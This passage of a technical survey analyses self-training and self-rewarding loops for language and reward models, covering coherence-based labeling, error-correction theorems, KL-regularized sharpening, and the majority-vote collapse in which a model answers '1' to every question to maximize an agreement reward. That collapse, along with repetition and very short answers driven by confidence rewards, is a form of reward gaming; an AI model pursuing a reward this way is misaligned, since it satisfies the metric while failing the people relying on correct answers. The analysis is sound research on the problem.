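- Leaving out the million human- and AI-labeled pairs, but keeping the unlabeled data and the justifications, gave 82.6%.

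So bare self-labels added only about one point, and most of the improvement came from the written reasons. The reasons brought in outside information even where the verdicts were self-labels, because the model that writes them was trained on about 40,500 examples with human-written feedback. The same examples served as the reward model's final training data. A justification doesn't make a verdict more likely to be right, because the second model writes one for whichever verdict it receives.

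Keeping too few or too many examples can lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues got lower accuracy when they kept 300,000 or 700,000 examples per round than when they kept 500,000. They attribute this to too little information at 300,000 and too many wrong labels at 700,000.

### Labels that have to agree with each other

*Internal coherence maximization* needs no human labels for the task. It searches for a set of labels that predict each other well and don't contradict each other. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives a version for large datasets:

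1. A pretrained model labels all the examples, and the algorithm repairs any contradictions.
2. The algorithm splits the data into parts.
3. For each part, it trains a model on all the other parts and uses that model to relabel the part it left out.
4. It repairs contradictions again, merges the new labels and trains the model on them. Then it returns to step 2.

Relabeling only the examples left out of training matters because a large model can repeat a hard label it has trained on. Each new label instead has to be based on the labels of other examples, which can correct an isolated mistake if similar examples have the right label.

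If labels only had to be predictable, the algorithm could give every example the same one. A consistency check can rule this out. For instance, if the data contain every pair in both orders, "the first response is better" can't be true of both versions. The algorithm keeps such related examples in the same part and repairs their labels together. But the check excludes only labelings that break a rule someone has written down. Always labeling the longer response as better would pass, because each label is easy to predict from the others and the labels stay consistent when the order changes.

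Whether coherent labels are also correct depends on the pretrained model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines coherence as the joint likelihood of the model's behaviours, so the most coherent labels have the shortest description under the pretrained model. It proves that self-improvement succeeds when this model approximates the process that generated the data well. The paper reports that coherence maximization and related methods have matched training on true labels, and it classifies the whole pipeline as semi-supervised because the pretrained model supplies outside information. For a reward model, the method therefore works only as well as human preferences fit the patterns already in the pretrained model.

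### When self-labels provably correct mistakes

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove that a model can become more accurate than its labeler without training on any true labels. Their main assumption, expansion, is defined using neighbours, which are inputs that small changes can make alike. For pairs of responses, a small change might be replacing a few words with synonyms. A class, such as "the first response is better", expands by a factor c if every small enough set of examples in it has a set of neighbours that is at least c times as large or covers the whole class.

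The theorem requires c to be above 3 and the labeler to be wrong on less than a third of each class. The training loss must also penalize the model for treating neighbours differently. Then

new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × labeler's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ,

where μ is the share of examples whose true label can change under one of the allowed small changes. If c is 6, the labeler is wrong on 15% of each class and μ is 1%, the new error is at most 8.4%.

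This works because a model that copies the labeler's mistakes on some set of pairs is also wrong on their neighbours, since it has to treat neighbours alike. There are more than three times as many neighbours as copied mistakes, so they include many pairs that the labeler got right. On those pairs, the model disagrees with its training labels. Copying the mistakes therefore causes more disagreement than correcting them would, so the best-fitting model corrects most of them.

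The theorem covers one round. If its assumptions hold in every later round with the same c, the bound is a contraction with factor 2/(c − 1), and the error settles at no more than 2cμ/(c − 3), or 4% in the example. At c = 3 the factor reaches 1 and this guarantee no longer holds. The theorem doesn't cover the loops of He and colleagues or Huang and colleagues as described, because those loops don't penalise inconsistency between neighbours. Also, Wei and colleagues' evidence for the expansion assumption comes from images, not text.

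Takahashi studies the usual kind of repeated self-training in a much simpler setting, a linear classifier with two classes that form round, noisy clouds of points. In each round, the classifier labels a fresh batch and is retrained on it with a ridge penalty. If there are few rounds, nearly hard labels and a confidence threshold work best. If there are many, soft labels and a small penalty are better, because small steps average out the noise. With many rounds and classes of equal size, the final classifier is about as accurate as one trained on the same amount of data with true labels. The calculations use a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, though they agree well with simulations. Takahashi also tuned the settings to minimize the true error, which a developer can't do without outside labels.

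Soft labels help here, even though their gain is 1, because of the penalty. With squared error, as in self-distillation, each round shrinks the weights fastest in the directions where the data vary least. The distance between the two clouds adds variation in the direction that separates them, which is the useful one. If the second moment is 2 in that direction and 1 elsewhere, a penalty of 0.1 leaves 95% of the useful weight after each round but only 91% of the rest. After ten rounds, the useful weight is 1.6 times as large relative to the others as it was at the start. The loop learns from unlabeled data here only because the useful direction has the most variation, and it has to stop before the penalty shrinks all the weights to zero.

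Unequal class sizes reduce accuracy even in this setting, because the classifier's constant term, which should favour the larger class, becomes too small compared with its other weights. Takahashi proposes freezing the constant at its initial value and moving gradually from soft to hard labels, which together almost restore the accuracy of training on true labels. If the model compares pairs of responses, researchers can avoid the imbalance by randomising the order within each pair, as He and colleagues do, but this isn't possible for a model that labels single responses as good or bad.

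*How Does Unlabeled Data Improve Generalization in Self-Training?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proves convergence for small neural networks with one hidden layer. The human-labeled data stay in the loss, and the self-labels are the model's exact predictions. The loop converges to the neighbourhood of a point on the line between the starting model and the true one. The number of human labels determines how far along the line that point is. With 64% of the labels that ordinary supervised learning would need, the point is at most 80% of the way to the true model, so at least a fifth of the initial error in the weights remains. More unlabeled data bring the loop closer to that point. The proof requires a starting model near the true one, Gaussian inputs and a network that can represent the true model exactly.

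### Why a taste for length is hard to remove

All these guarantees assume something about the labeler's mistakes that may not hold for preference data. In *Why the pseudo label based semi-supervised learning algorithm is effective?*, Min, Ge and Tai (2022) explicitly assume that a model trained on data with some randomly wrong labels will fit the correct labels and not the wrong ones. Under that assumption, a single round on unlimited unlabeled data gives the same error bound as training on true labels, provided the starting error is below a threshold under 50%. The assumption is plausible for random mistakes, because no simple rule predicts them. But if a labeler favors long responses, a simple rule does predict its mistakes, and the next model can learn that rule more easily than good judgement.

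The same bias breaks the expansion argument. In some pairs, the shorter response is better but the labeler picks the longer one. Replacing words with synonyms barely changes the lengths, so in neighbouring pairs the shorter response is still better and the labeler still picks the longer one. So the set of mistakes has few neighbours outside itself, and c is close to 1, but the theorem requires c to be greater than 3.

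It also makes the ridge penalty's useful effect harmful. If length varies more than quality in the pool, the weight on length shrinks more slowly than the weight on quality, so the loop's predictions depend more and more on length.

Wei and colleagues assume that every input has one correct label. But when annotators split 60 to 40 on a pair, there may be no mistake to correct, and a loop that converges to certainty loses information about what people want. Soft or sampled labels are safer for such pairs.

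The theory also suggests remedies. One is to choose small changes that break the suspected bias. If a developer pads the better, shorter response or condenses the worse, longer one without changing its quality, then pairs with a short winner become neighbours of pairs with a long winner, and correct labels can spread between them. The model is then trained on a label made for a different input, so the label should be a bounded preference, not a raw score. Another remedy is to build a pool in which length is unrelated to quality. Takahashi cites earlier work on linear models in which self-training on such data reduced the weight on the irrelevant feature to zero.

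Developers can use either remedy only if they suspect the bias. Before the first round, they can split a small set of human-labeled pairs by whether the longer or the shorter response won, and measure the labeler's accuracy on each part. If the longer response won in 60% of the pairs, and the labeler is right on 90% of those and 30% of the rest, its average accuracy is 66%. Repeated majority votes would lower that average to 60%, and all the remaining mistakes would be on pairs where the shorter response was better.

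## Account for a policy that produces both the answers and the rewards

When a reward model relabels a fixed pool of pairs, only the labels change from round to round. In a self-rewarding or majority-vote loop, the policy produces both the responses and the rewards, so the texts change too.

A changing pool of self-labeled data does no harm by itself. In the linear loop that uses exact scores as self-labels, these data cancel out of the fixed point, so it stays the same even if they change every round. If the outside labels and the penalty together constrain the model in every direction, each round also moves the model closer to the fixed point, with distances weighted by wA + rI. Harm can arise when the policy's own habits determine what counts as a good answer, because training then strengthens those habits.

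### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Traffic forecasts change traffic, because drivers avoid the roads that a forecast marks as busy. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this effect in *Performative Prediction* and asked when repeated retraining settles down in spite of it. In their setting, using a model with parameters θ produces a data distribution D(θ), and each round fits the next model to that distribution. Their condition involves three numbers:

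- ε, the sensitivity of the data: if the parameters change by a distance d, the average data point moves by at most εd.
- L, the smoothness of the loss: if a data point moves by d, the gradient of the loss changes by at most Ld.
- m, the strong convexity of the loss: if the parameters move by d, the gradient changes by at least md.

Retraining converges to a single point from any start if

εL / m < 1.

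The proof compares two models that differ by d. Their data differ by at most εd, so the gradients of their losses differ by at most Lεd at any given point. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least m, a difference of that size can shift the minimum by at most Lεd/m. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εL/m, and Banach's theorem applies.

For a model that predicts a single number with squared error, L equals m, so the ratio is the sensitivity, ε. If the data average 1 + 0.5θ when the model predicts θ, retraining is the loop with gain 0.5 that converges to 2. When a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, the data follow the model exactly, so the sensitivity is 1 and the model drifts. A filter that exaggerates the model's tendencies raises the sensitivity above 1, and outside data lower it. If outside data make up a share w of every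 round, the sensitivity falls to (1 − w)ε, so a loop with a sensitivity of 1.1 needs more than 9% outside data to converge.

When retraining no longer changes the model, the model is the best fit to the data it causes, but it isn't necessarily a good model.

For language models, the condition is only a rough guide, because a neural network's loss is not strongly convex and so there is no m to put into the formula. Majority voting can also make the training data change abruptly. With two possible answers and enough samples, moving one answer's probability from 49.9% to 50.1% reverses the label, and no finite ε can bound such a change. Theorems about self-rewarding therefore track a simpler quantity than the distance between models, such as the probability of the leading answer.

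### Replacing the written grade with a formula

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models, which grade their own responses. According to *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, other researchers then made the rewards more consistent from round to round and extended the method to models that process images. In several of these experiments, performance rose quickly in the first rounds and then levelled off.

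A written grade has no formula, so *Why Self-Rewarding Works* replaces it with the log-probability of the whole response. In their 2026 study of sharpening, He and colleagues mainly analyse majority votes on questions with a checkable answer, and explicitly exclude general self-rewarding loops like that of Yuan and colleagues. Neither paper's theorem therefore covers the original method as Yuan and colleagues ran it.

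Both analyses use the same kind of update. The new policy maximizes its expected reward minus β times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old policy, which measures how far the new policy has moved. The exact solution multiplies the probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the reward is the log-probability, the factor is the old probability to the power 1/β, so

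new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β).

With a KL weight of 1, each round squares every probability. For two responses, this is the toy loop that squares the odds. For any KL weight β, each round multiplies the log-odds between any two responses by 1 + 1/β. This factor is always above 1, so a stronger KL penalty slows the sharpening but can't stop it.

The reason is that the penalty measures distance from the latest policy, which moves every round. If it always measured distance from the first policy, the update would be

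new log-odds = initial log-odds + old log-odds / β.

The gain would then be 1/β, and for β above 1 the log-odds would converge to β/(β − 1) times their initial value. With β = 2, for example, a response that starts at 60% probability against one alternative would settle at 69%.

The log-probability reward can also favour a different answer from the one a majority vote would pick. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time, in 600 different wordings with a probability of 0.1% each. It gives one wrong answer the other 40% of the time, in 40 wordings with a probability of 1% each. The right answer wins the vote. But squaring the probabilities of the wordings raises the wrong answer's probability to 87% after one round and 99.9% after two, because each of its wordings is more likely.

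### A contraction that only guarantees confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* measures confidence with a "policy condition number", which is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. If that probability is 50% on one prompt and 1% on another, the number is (2 + 100)/2 = 51. The lowest possible value is 1, when the model is certain of its response to every prompt.

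The theorem concerns a loop of T rounds, with n examples per round. It makes these assumptions:

- The class of models contains the exact solution of each update.
- The KL weight β is at most of the order of 1/√n.
- In every round, including at the start, the model gives its favourite response to any prompt a probability of at least c, the minimum confidence.
- The log-probability of the favourite response always exceeds that of the runner-up by at least a fixed margin.

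The theorem then bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favourite response a probability of 1 − δ or less. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this share is at most

1/(margin × δ × √n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)],

where κ₀ is the condition number of the first model. The first term in the brackets stays the same however many rounds follow, and the second shrinks with every round. The paper concludes that repetition rescues a loop from a poor starting model.

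This conclusion rests on a recurrence for the condition number. The proof sketch in the main text has the same round's condition number on both sides, so it doesn't connect one round to the next. The appendix has the correct version, which has the form

κₜ ≤ M + K√κₜ₋₁,

where M is 1 + 1/c and K is of the order of 1/√n. The square root grows slowly, so the right-hand side is a contraction above its fixed point, with a factor of about 1/(1 + √(nc)). For n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, that factor is 1/11.

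The recurrence is valid, but it adds nothing to the assumptions. Its fixed point, 101 in this example, is above M. If every favourite response has a probability of at least 0.01, the condition number cannot exceed 100. The contraction therefore lowers the bound towards a value that the assumptions already rule out.

The theorem itself has the same problem. Since κ₀ is at most 1/c, the second term in the brackets is never larger than the first, so infinitely many rounds at most halve the single-round bound. The paper's formula for the number of rounds needed to remove the first model's influence contains log(cκ₀), which is never positive. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't show that repetition overcomes a bad start.

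The bound is also weak for long responses. If the model gives each token of its most likely response a probability of 0.9, a response of 200 tokens has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. With c that small, the bound is uninformative unless each round has more than a billion examples.

Even without the theorem, the exact update shows that confidence rises. With 10,000 examples and β = 0.01, the update raises every probability to the power 101. If the favourite response starts at 30% and the runner-up at 25%, the favourite is about 100 million times as likely as the runner-up after one round. Limited data can prevent this. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the favourite has a probability of 50% or less after a single round on at least a fraction of about √(κ₀/n) of prompts.

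The paper uses "optimal" to mean only the response to which the model assigns the highest probability. It says this explicitly and notes that the early rounds do not fit any external preference. A model that always answers "7" has a condition number of 1, the best possible value, and so does a model that is just as certain of a different answer, so shrinking the condition number doesn't bring models closer together.

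Confidence does have one practical benefit, which is that it makes the most likely response easier to find. Language models often write by picking the most likely token at each step, which is called greedy decoding, and this can miss the most likely response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and two equally likely responses begin with A but only one begins with B. Greedy decoding chooses A and ends with a response of probability 0.3, missing the response that begins with B, which has probability 0.4. If a response has a probability above 0.5, greedy decoding always finds it.

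### The first majority wins

The majority-vote theorem of He and colleagues is easier to interpret. The reward is 1 for an answer that matches the vote and 0 otherwise, so an exact update multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e^(1/β), or about 2.72 when the KL weight β is 1. The table follows a leading answer that starts at 30%, with every other answer less likely. The last column shows what would happen if the KL penalty always measured distance from the first policy.

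| Round | Penalty relative to the latest policy | Penalty relative to the first policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 76% | 54% |
| 3 | 90% | 54% |
| 4 | 96% | 54% |

So four fully optimized rounds raise the leading answer's probability from less than a third to nearly 1. By the theorem, this probability converges to 1 at a rate of e^(−1/β), or 0.37 here. Each round multiplies the odds against the leading answer by exactly this factor. The remaining error shrinks more slowly at first, from 70% to 46% in the first round, and approaches this rate only later. In practice, training takes a small step each round instead of solving the update exactly, so convergence takes more rounds.

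The theorem assumes that every update makes progress and that the winner of the vote never changes. He et al. tested both assumptions on four mathematics problems, with 1,024 responses per vote. The probabilities of the leading answers rose from 7–15% to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps, and the winner of the vote never changed.

Ordinary runs use far fewer responses, often eight, so the result depends more on chance. Suppose a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%. In a majority vote of seven responses, the less likely answer wins 39% of the time. A fully optimized round on that label would cut the leading answer from 55% to 31%, and later votes would probably favour the other answer. Small steps reduce this risk because they average over many votes.

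If the vote stays the same, the final policy is the first policy restricted to responses with the winning answer. Its accuracy on the training questions is therefore the accuracy of the first vote. Consider two kinds of question:

- On the first kind, the right answer leads with 40%, and the wrong answers are scattered.
- On the second kind, a wrong answer leads with 35%, and the right answer has 20%.

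If half the questions are of each kind, accuracy rises from 30% to 50%. If four fifths are of the second kind, accuracy falls from 24% to 20%. In both cases, the model's confidence in every answer it gives rises to 100%.

Confidence tracks correctness, in this sense, when the answers the model favours are right often enough. The log-probability reward has the same limitation, except that the most likely response comes to dominate instead of the most common answer. He et al. extend their argument to other rewards that rise with the model's own probability, but give only a proof sketch.

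### Keeping the best samples has the same effect

A loop can sharpen a policy even if the training step uses no explicit reward. Image generators often show a user several versions of a picture, and the user's favourites may end up in the training data of a later model. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their setup, a chooser picks one of K samples with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the sample's reward, and the next model trains only on the chosen samples.

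If K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of every sample by e^r and rescales. After t rounds the factor is e^(tr), the same as after a single round of RLHF with a KL weight of 1/t. So four rounds with a KL weight of 1 move the policy as far as one round with a weight of ¼. A developer who wants to limit the total change has to consider the number of rounds as well as the size of each step.

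A small K slows the process, because a round can multiply a sample's probability by at most K. With four candidates, a sample that starts at 0.1% can't exceed 26% after four rounds. But Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises every round, by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The average stops rising only when all samples have the same reward, and in the limit only the highest-reward samples remain.

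If people do the choosing, their choices are outside labels, and the loop's outputs move towards what they like and become less varied. The reward also stays fixed, unlike in a self-rewarding loop. Ferbach and colleagues also tested a reward based on confidence, using a model that generated small pictures in ten categories. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500, favouring those that a fixed classifier was most confident about. Although the reward didn't explicitly favour any category, the shares of the ten categories grew increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some of them. In a self-rewarding loop, the classifier would also train on the unequal data.

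When two thirds of the training data were real pictures, the shares stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose. A simple argument shows how real data can limit the change. Suppose chosen samples make up a share s of each round's data, and samples from the original distribution make up the rest. The new probability of any sample is then at most

(1 − s) × original probability + sK × previous probability.

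If sK is below 1, a sample's probability can never exceed (1 − s)/(1 − sK) times its original value. With four candidates (K = 4) and 10% chosen samples (s = 0.1), no sample becomes more than 1.5 times as likely as it was originally. The condition resembles the one in performative prediction, with K corresponding to the sensitivity and s to the share of data that the model influences.

### Five rewards that rise and then fall

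He and colleagues trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes as the reward and once with the true answers. They measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems. At first, the majority-vote model was at least as accurate as the one trained on true answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

They found the same rise and fall with four other rewards based on the model's own confidence, but the models failed in different ways:

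- Majority voting and self-certainty degraded most slowly. Self-certainty rewards next-token predictions that are far from uniform.
- The probability of the whole response led to very short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 35% and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.003%.
- Two rewards that average confidence over the tokens led to repetition. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it raises the average. For example, adding 90 tokens with probability 0.99 to 10 tokens with probability 0.5 raises the average log-probability from −0.69 to −0.08.

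The researchers then varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of responses per question. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They suggest the limit may be fundamental, although they found that very small training sets avoided collapse.

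To see what happens on single questions, they trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using the average log-probability of its tokens as the reward. Its greedy answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether or not that answer was right. On the two problems that improved, the sample with the highest reward was usually right while the greedy answer was still wrong. So sharpening can correct a greedy answer, but only if the model already ranks a correct one above it.

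In a further experiment, a real network departed far from the theorem. He and colleagues collected eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, fixed the rewards, and made 1,024 updates without collecting new responses. The model reached the maximum reward, as the formula for the exact update predicts when the KL weight is small enough. Under that formula, training on one question doesn't affect the answers to others, but the model's accuracy on all three sets of competition problems dropped to zero.

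### One answer to every question

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found an even clearer collapse in a majority-vote loop. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 17,000 difficult problems, using 32 responses per question. Accuracy on held-out tests peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell. After 1,200 steps, the model gave the final answer "1" to every question, along with a few meaningless words or symbols.

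This is a degenerate fixed point of the majority-vote loop. Shafayat and colleagues point out that it is an optimal policy under the reward, which measures agreement and never checks the answer against the question. When the policy collapsed, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. Their KL penalty did little to prevent this because its weight was only 0.001. With a reward of at most 1, the best policy under such a penalty could multiply the odds of an answer by e^1000.

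Under the assumptions of He and colleagues' theorem, the model would converge to its first majority answer on each question, and those answers differ between questions. A model that always answers "1" must have changed its majority answer on most questions during training, which the theorem doesn't predict. Both outcomes earn the maximum reward, so the reward doesn't favour either. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on difficult problems, giving the same answer every time is easier to learn than solving them.

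Their results on easier problems fit this explanation. When they kept only the easiest third of the questions, the model showed no collapse in three passes. The result was the same whether they selected questions by the original model's accuracy or by how often its most common answer appeared, which requires no outside labels. The reward quickly reached about 0.9 on these questions, so further agreement could raise it only slightly. The researchers note that a longer run might still collapse.

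### How much of the early gain is real

The model did improve before it collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues found that its accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at about twice that of the original model. With two of their three training sets, the peak roughly matched the accuracy of a model trained on true answers. With the difficult set, it reached about 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually gave.

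Sharpening can produce such gains without new knowledge. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and scatters the rest over many wrong ones, a vote over many responses is almost always right, but a single response is usually wrong. Training on the votes teaches the model to give in one attempt the answer it previously needed many attempts to find. This is useful because generating one response takes much less compute than generating 32.

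Some of the improvement may come simply from learning the expected output format, such as marking the final answer so that a program can find it. He et al. cite research that attributes the early gains to this. The comparison with true answers doesn't rule it out, because training on true answers also teaches the format.

There is also some evidence of improvement beyond sharpening. When Shafayat and colleagues ran the loop directly on test questions, without using the correct answers, the accuracy of single responses rose, and the accuracy of a 32-response majority vote rose slightly too. Sharpening alone doesn't change the leading answers, so it would have left the vote's accuracy the same. Some votes must therefore have changed from wrong to right. The theorem treats each question separately, so it can't explain either these corrections or a model that answers "1" to everything.

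## Measure how an update on one example moves the others

A training step on one problem also changes a model's answers to other problems, because the same weights produce all of them. This can spread a correct method to similar problems, or it can push the model towards answering "1" to every problem. The neural tangent kernel measures this influence, and a developer can compute it before training starts.

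### The tangent kernel

Let f(i) be the model's output on example i, such as the margin of a pair or the log-odds of an answer. Its gradient, g(i), lists how fast this output changes with each weight. The kernel is the table of inner products

K(i, j) = g(i) · g(j).

A gradient step on example j changes the weights by some small multiple s of g(j), which moves the output on example i by about s × K(i, j). If K(i, j) is positive, the two outputs move in the same direction. If it is zero, a step on j leaves the output on i unchanged. The diagonal entry K(j, j) gives the effect of a step on j on its own output.

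In a linear model, g(i) is the feature vector. The two-state loop that diverges under TD learning has features 1 and 2, so K(1, 1) is 1 and K(2, 1) is 2. In a lookup table, K(i, j) is zero whenever i and j differ. In a neural network the gradients depend on the weights, so the kernel changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, who introduced the kernel in 2018, showed that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide networks.

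### Two precedents from deep Q-learning

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, used the kernel to ask when a step of Q-learning is a contraction. For a small learning rate α, one step changes the predicted values by about

α × K × D × (targets − values),

where D holds each example's share of the data. The three parts of the deadly triad appear here as factors: K comes from function approximation, D from the data, and the targets from bootstrapping. With a fixed kernel and a small enough learning rate, the step is a contraction if every example satisfies

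(1 + γ) × influence of all other examples ≤ (1 − γ) × influence of the example on itself,

where each influence is the size of a kernel entry times a share of the data. At a discount of 0.99, all the other examples together may have only 0.5% of the example's influence on itself. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive. It is also not necessary, because the two-state loop violates it with 97% of the data from state 2 and converges anyway.

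They then built an algorithm that cancels the influence between examples in the same batch by inverting the batch's kernel. The algorithm learned simulated robot-control tasks without a delayed labeler, but it still diverged occasionally with one common type of network.

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, found a more practical test for Q-learning on a fixed dataset. Once the kernel settles, each small step multiplies the vector of errors by I + ηA, where η is the learning rate and

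A = γK(target inputs, training inputs) − K(training inputs, training inputs).

If any eigenvalue of A has a positive real part, the errors grow, because a step raises the target by more than it raises the prediction. For the two-state loop with data from state 1 only, A is 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98. In experiments with different discounts, the largest eigenvalue was positive in exactly the runs that later diverged. For one small network, Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 and predicted that the values would become infinite at step 605. The network failed at that step.

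The same matrix, with γ = 1, applies to a reward model that labels its own data. The matrix is zero if the labeler scores the same input that the model trains on. It covers all the weights, but only while the kernel stays roughly the same, whereas the earlier eigenvalue check was exact only for a final linear layer.

Yue and colleagues also found a remedy in layer normalization, which rescales the activity inside each layer to a standard size. In a two-layer network without it, raising the prediction at one point raised the prediction at a distant point about 4.5 times as much. With it, the influence faded with distance. Their theory doesn't cover averaged labelers or newly collected data. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) later proved that layer normalization combined with a penalty on the weights can make TD learning converge on off-policy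 data without a delayed labeler. The paper notes that the values at the fixed point may still be wrong. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) continues this work by adapting the kernel to conditions closer to real Q-learning.

### Small training sets stay stable

Majority-vote loops can't diverge in this way, but influence between problems still matters. In a 2026 study of such loops, He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on random subsets of a mathematics problem set. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems each, so problems in small subsets came up far more often.

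| Problems | Visits to each problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | stable |
| 128 | 150 | stable |
| 512 | 38 | reward rises, accuracy falls |
| 2,048 | 9 | reward rises, accuracy falls |
| 8,192 | 2 | reward rises, accuracy falls |
| 16,384 | 1 | reward rises, accuracy falls |

They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds. The runs with 32 problems never collapsed and those with 512 always did.

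He et al. suggest that a model trained on a few problems memorizes isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the model's KL divergence from the original was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The model therefore moved less when trained on fewer problems, but this doesn't explain why moving further should end in collapse. Their sharpening theorem can't explain the difference either, because it gives the same result for any number of problems.

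Stability also didn't depend on correct labels. In another run, they chose 32 problems whose initial majority votes were almost all wrong. The model became consistently wrong on them but didn't collapse, and its accuracy on two sets of competition problems improved.

### The average push from three votes

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains the effect of dataset size with a model simple enough to solve. Each problem has two possible answers, + and −. The policy answers + with probability p = σ(z), where the answer logit z is the log-odds of +. Each update takes a majority vote over three answers.

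A rewarded + raises z in proportion to 1 − p, and a rewarded − lowers it in proportion to p. All three answers are + with probability p³ and − with probability (1 − p)³, and the effects of two-to-one votes cancel on average. The average push on z is therefore

F = p³(1 − p) − (1 − p)³p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The push is always toward the answer that is already ahead. It is zero at p = ½ and grows with the size of the logit until |z| is about 1.32, where the leading answer has a probability of 79%. Beyond that, it shrinks toward zero as the policy becomes certain.

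### How a shared direction takes over

In Ding's model, the logit of each problem is z = u + λv. Each problem has its own u, while all N problems share v, which could be a preference for a particular number or answer format. The coupling λ sets how strongly v affects each logit, and the kernel entry for any two different problems is λ².

Suppose half the problems lean towards +, with logits of 0.5, and half lean towards −, with logits of −0.5. Their pushes on v cancel. If sampling noise then raises every logit by 0.1, the problems at 0.6 push v up by 0.067 and those at −0.4 push it down by only 0.047, so v rises further. If the logits had started at 2 and −2, the same shift would make the upward push 0.076 and the downward push 0.084, and v would fall back. So a shared shift grows while the problems are in the uncertain range, with logits below 1.32 in size, and shrinks once they leave it.

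Whether the shift grows enough to change any answers depends on a race. Each problem's own parameter learns only when that problem comes up, but v learns from every problem. Adding problems therefore slows the sharpening of each one without slowing v. If a is the typical size of the logits and w is the shared shift, then on average one step changes them as follows:

- a grows by (η/N) × F(a)
- w grows by ηλ² × F′(a) × w, where F′ is the slope of F

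Dividing the second line by the first removes the learning rate and the time. Adding up the growth from the initial confidence a to the edge of the uncertain range then gives

log of total growth = λ²N × log(0.0962 / F(a)),

where 0.0962 is the strongest possible push and the logarithms are natural. In Ding's simulations, collapse sets in when this quantity reaches about 2.6, which is 13-fold growth. That number comes from the simulations because it depends on the size of the random shift at the start.

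For a coupling of 0.1 and an initial confidence of 0.5, F is 0.0576 and the logarithm is 0.514. The critical number of problems is then 2.6 / (0.01 × 0.514), or about 500. At an initial confidence of 1.0, the logarithm is 0.057 and the critical number is about 4,500.

| Initial confidence | Probability of leading answer | Critical number, formula | Critical number, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 54% | 160 | 189 |
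| 0.5 | 62% | 500 | 536 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 4,500 | – |
| 1.1 | 75% | 10,100 | 8,740 |
| 1.4 | 80% | no collapse | no collapse |

In these simulations, 80% of the initial majorities were correct. Below the critical number, accuracy stayed near 80%. Above it, every problem ended with the same answer, so accuracy fell to 50% while the reward rose to 0.999.

Doubling the coupling cuts the critical number to about a quarter. Batch size matters much less, since a 16-fold increase only roughly doubled the critical number. With GRPO, a common training algorithm for language models, taking 16 votes instead of 3 raised the critical number from 548 to 1,557. The Adam optimizer raised it about ninefold at a coupling of 0.2.

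The 500 problems look very close to the threshold that He and colleagues found, between 128 and 512, but they depend on a coupling of 0.1, which Ding chose and didn't measure in a language model. A coupling of 0.2 would have given about 130. The theory explains why there is a threshold and why larger sets are unstable. It also fits He and colleagues' runs, where the shared weights received 600 updates whatever the size of the set, while visits to each problem fell from 600 to about one as the set grew. And it would explain why Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse on easy problems, where the model's answers already mostly agreed.

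### Some influence is protective

A real network has many shared directions, so Ding replaces λ with three averages taken from the kernel:

- The shared coupling, kᵤ, is the average entry for two different problems. It measures how far a step on one problem moves the others towards the same answer.
- The protective coupling, kₛ, is the same average after reversing the sign for pairs of problems on which the model prefers different answers. It measures how far a step on one problem strengthens the current answers to the others.
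- The separate effect, k, is the average diagonal entry minus both couplings.

The growth formula becomes

log of total growth = log(0.0962 / F(a)) × N kᵤ / (k + N kₛ).

With a positive protective coupling, adding problems also makes each one sharpen faster, so the growth levels off. If it levels off below 2.6, collapse does not occur, however many problems there are.

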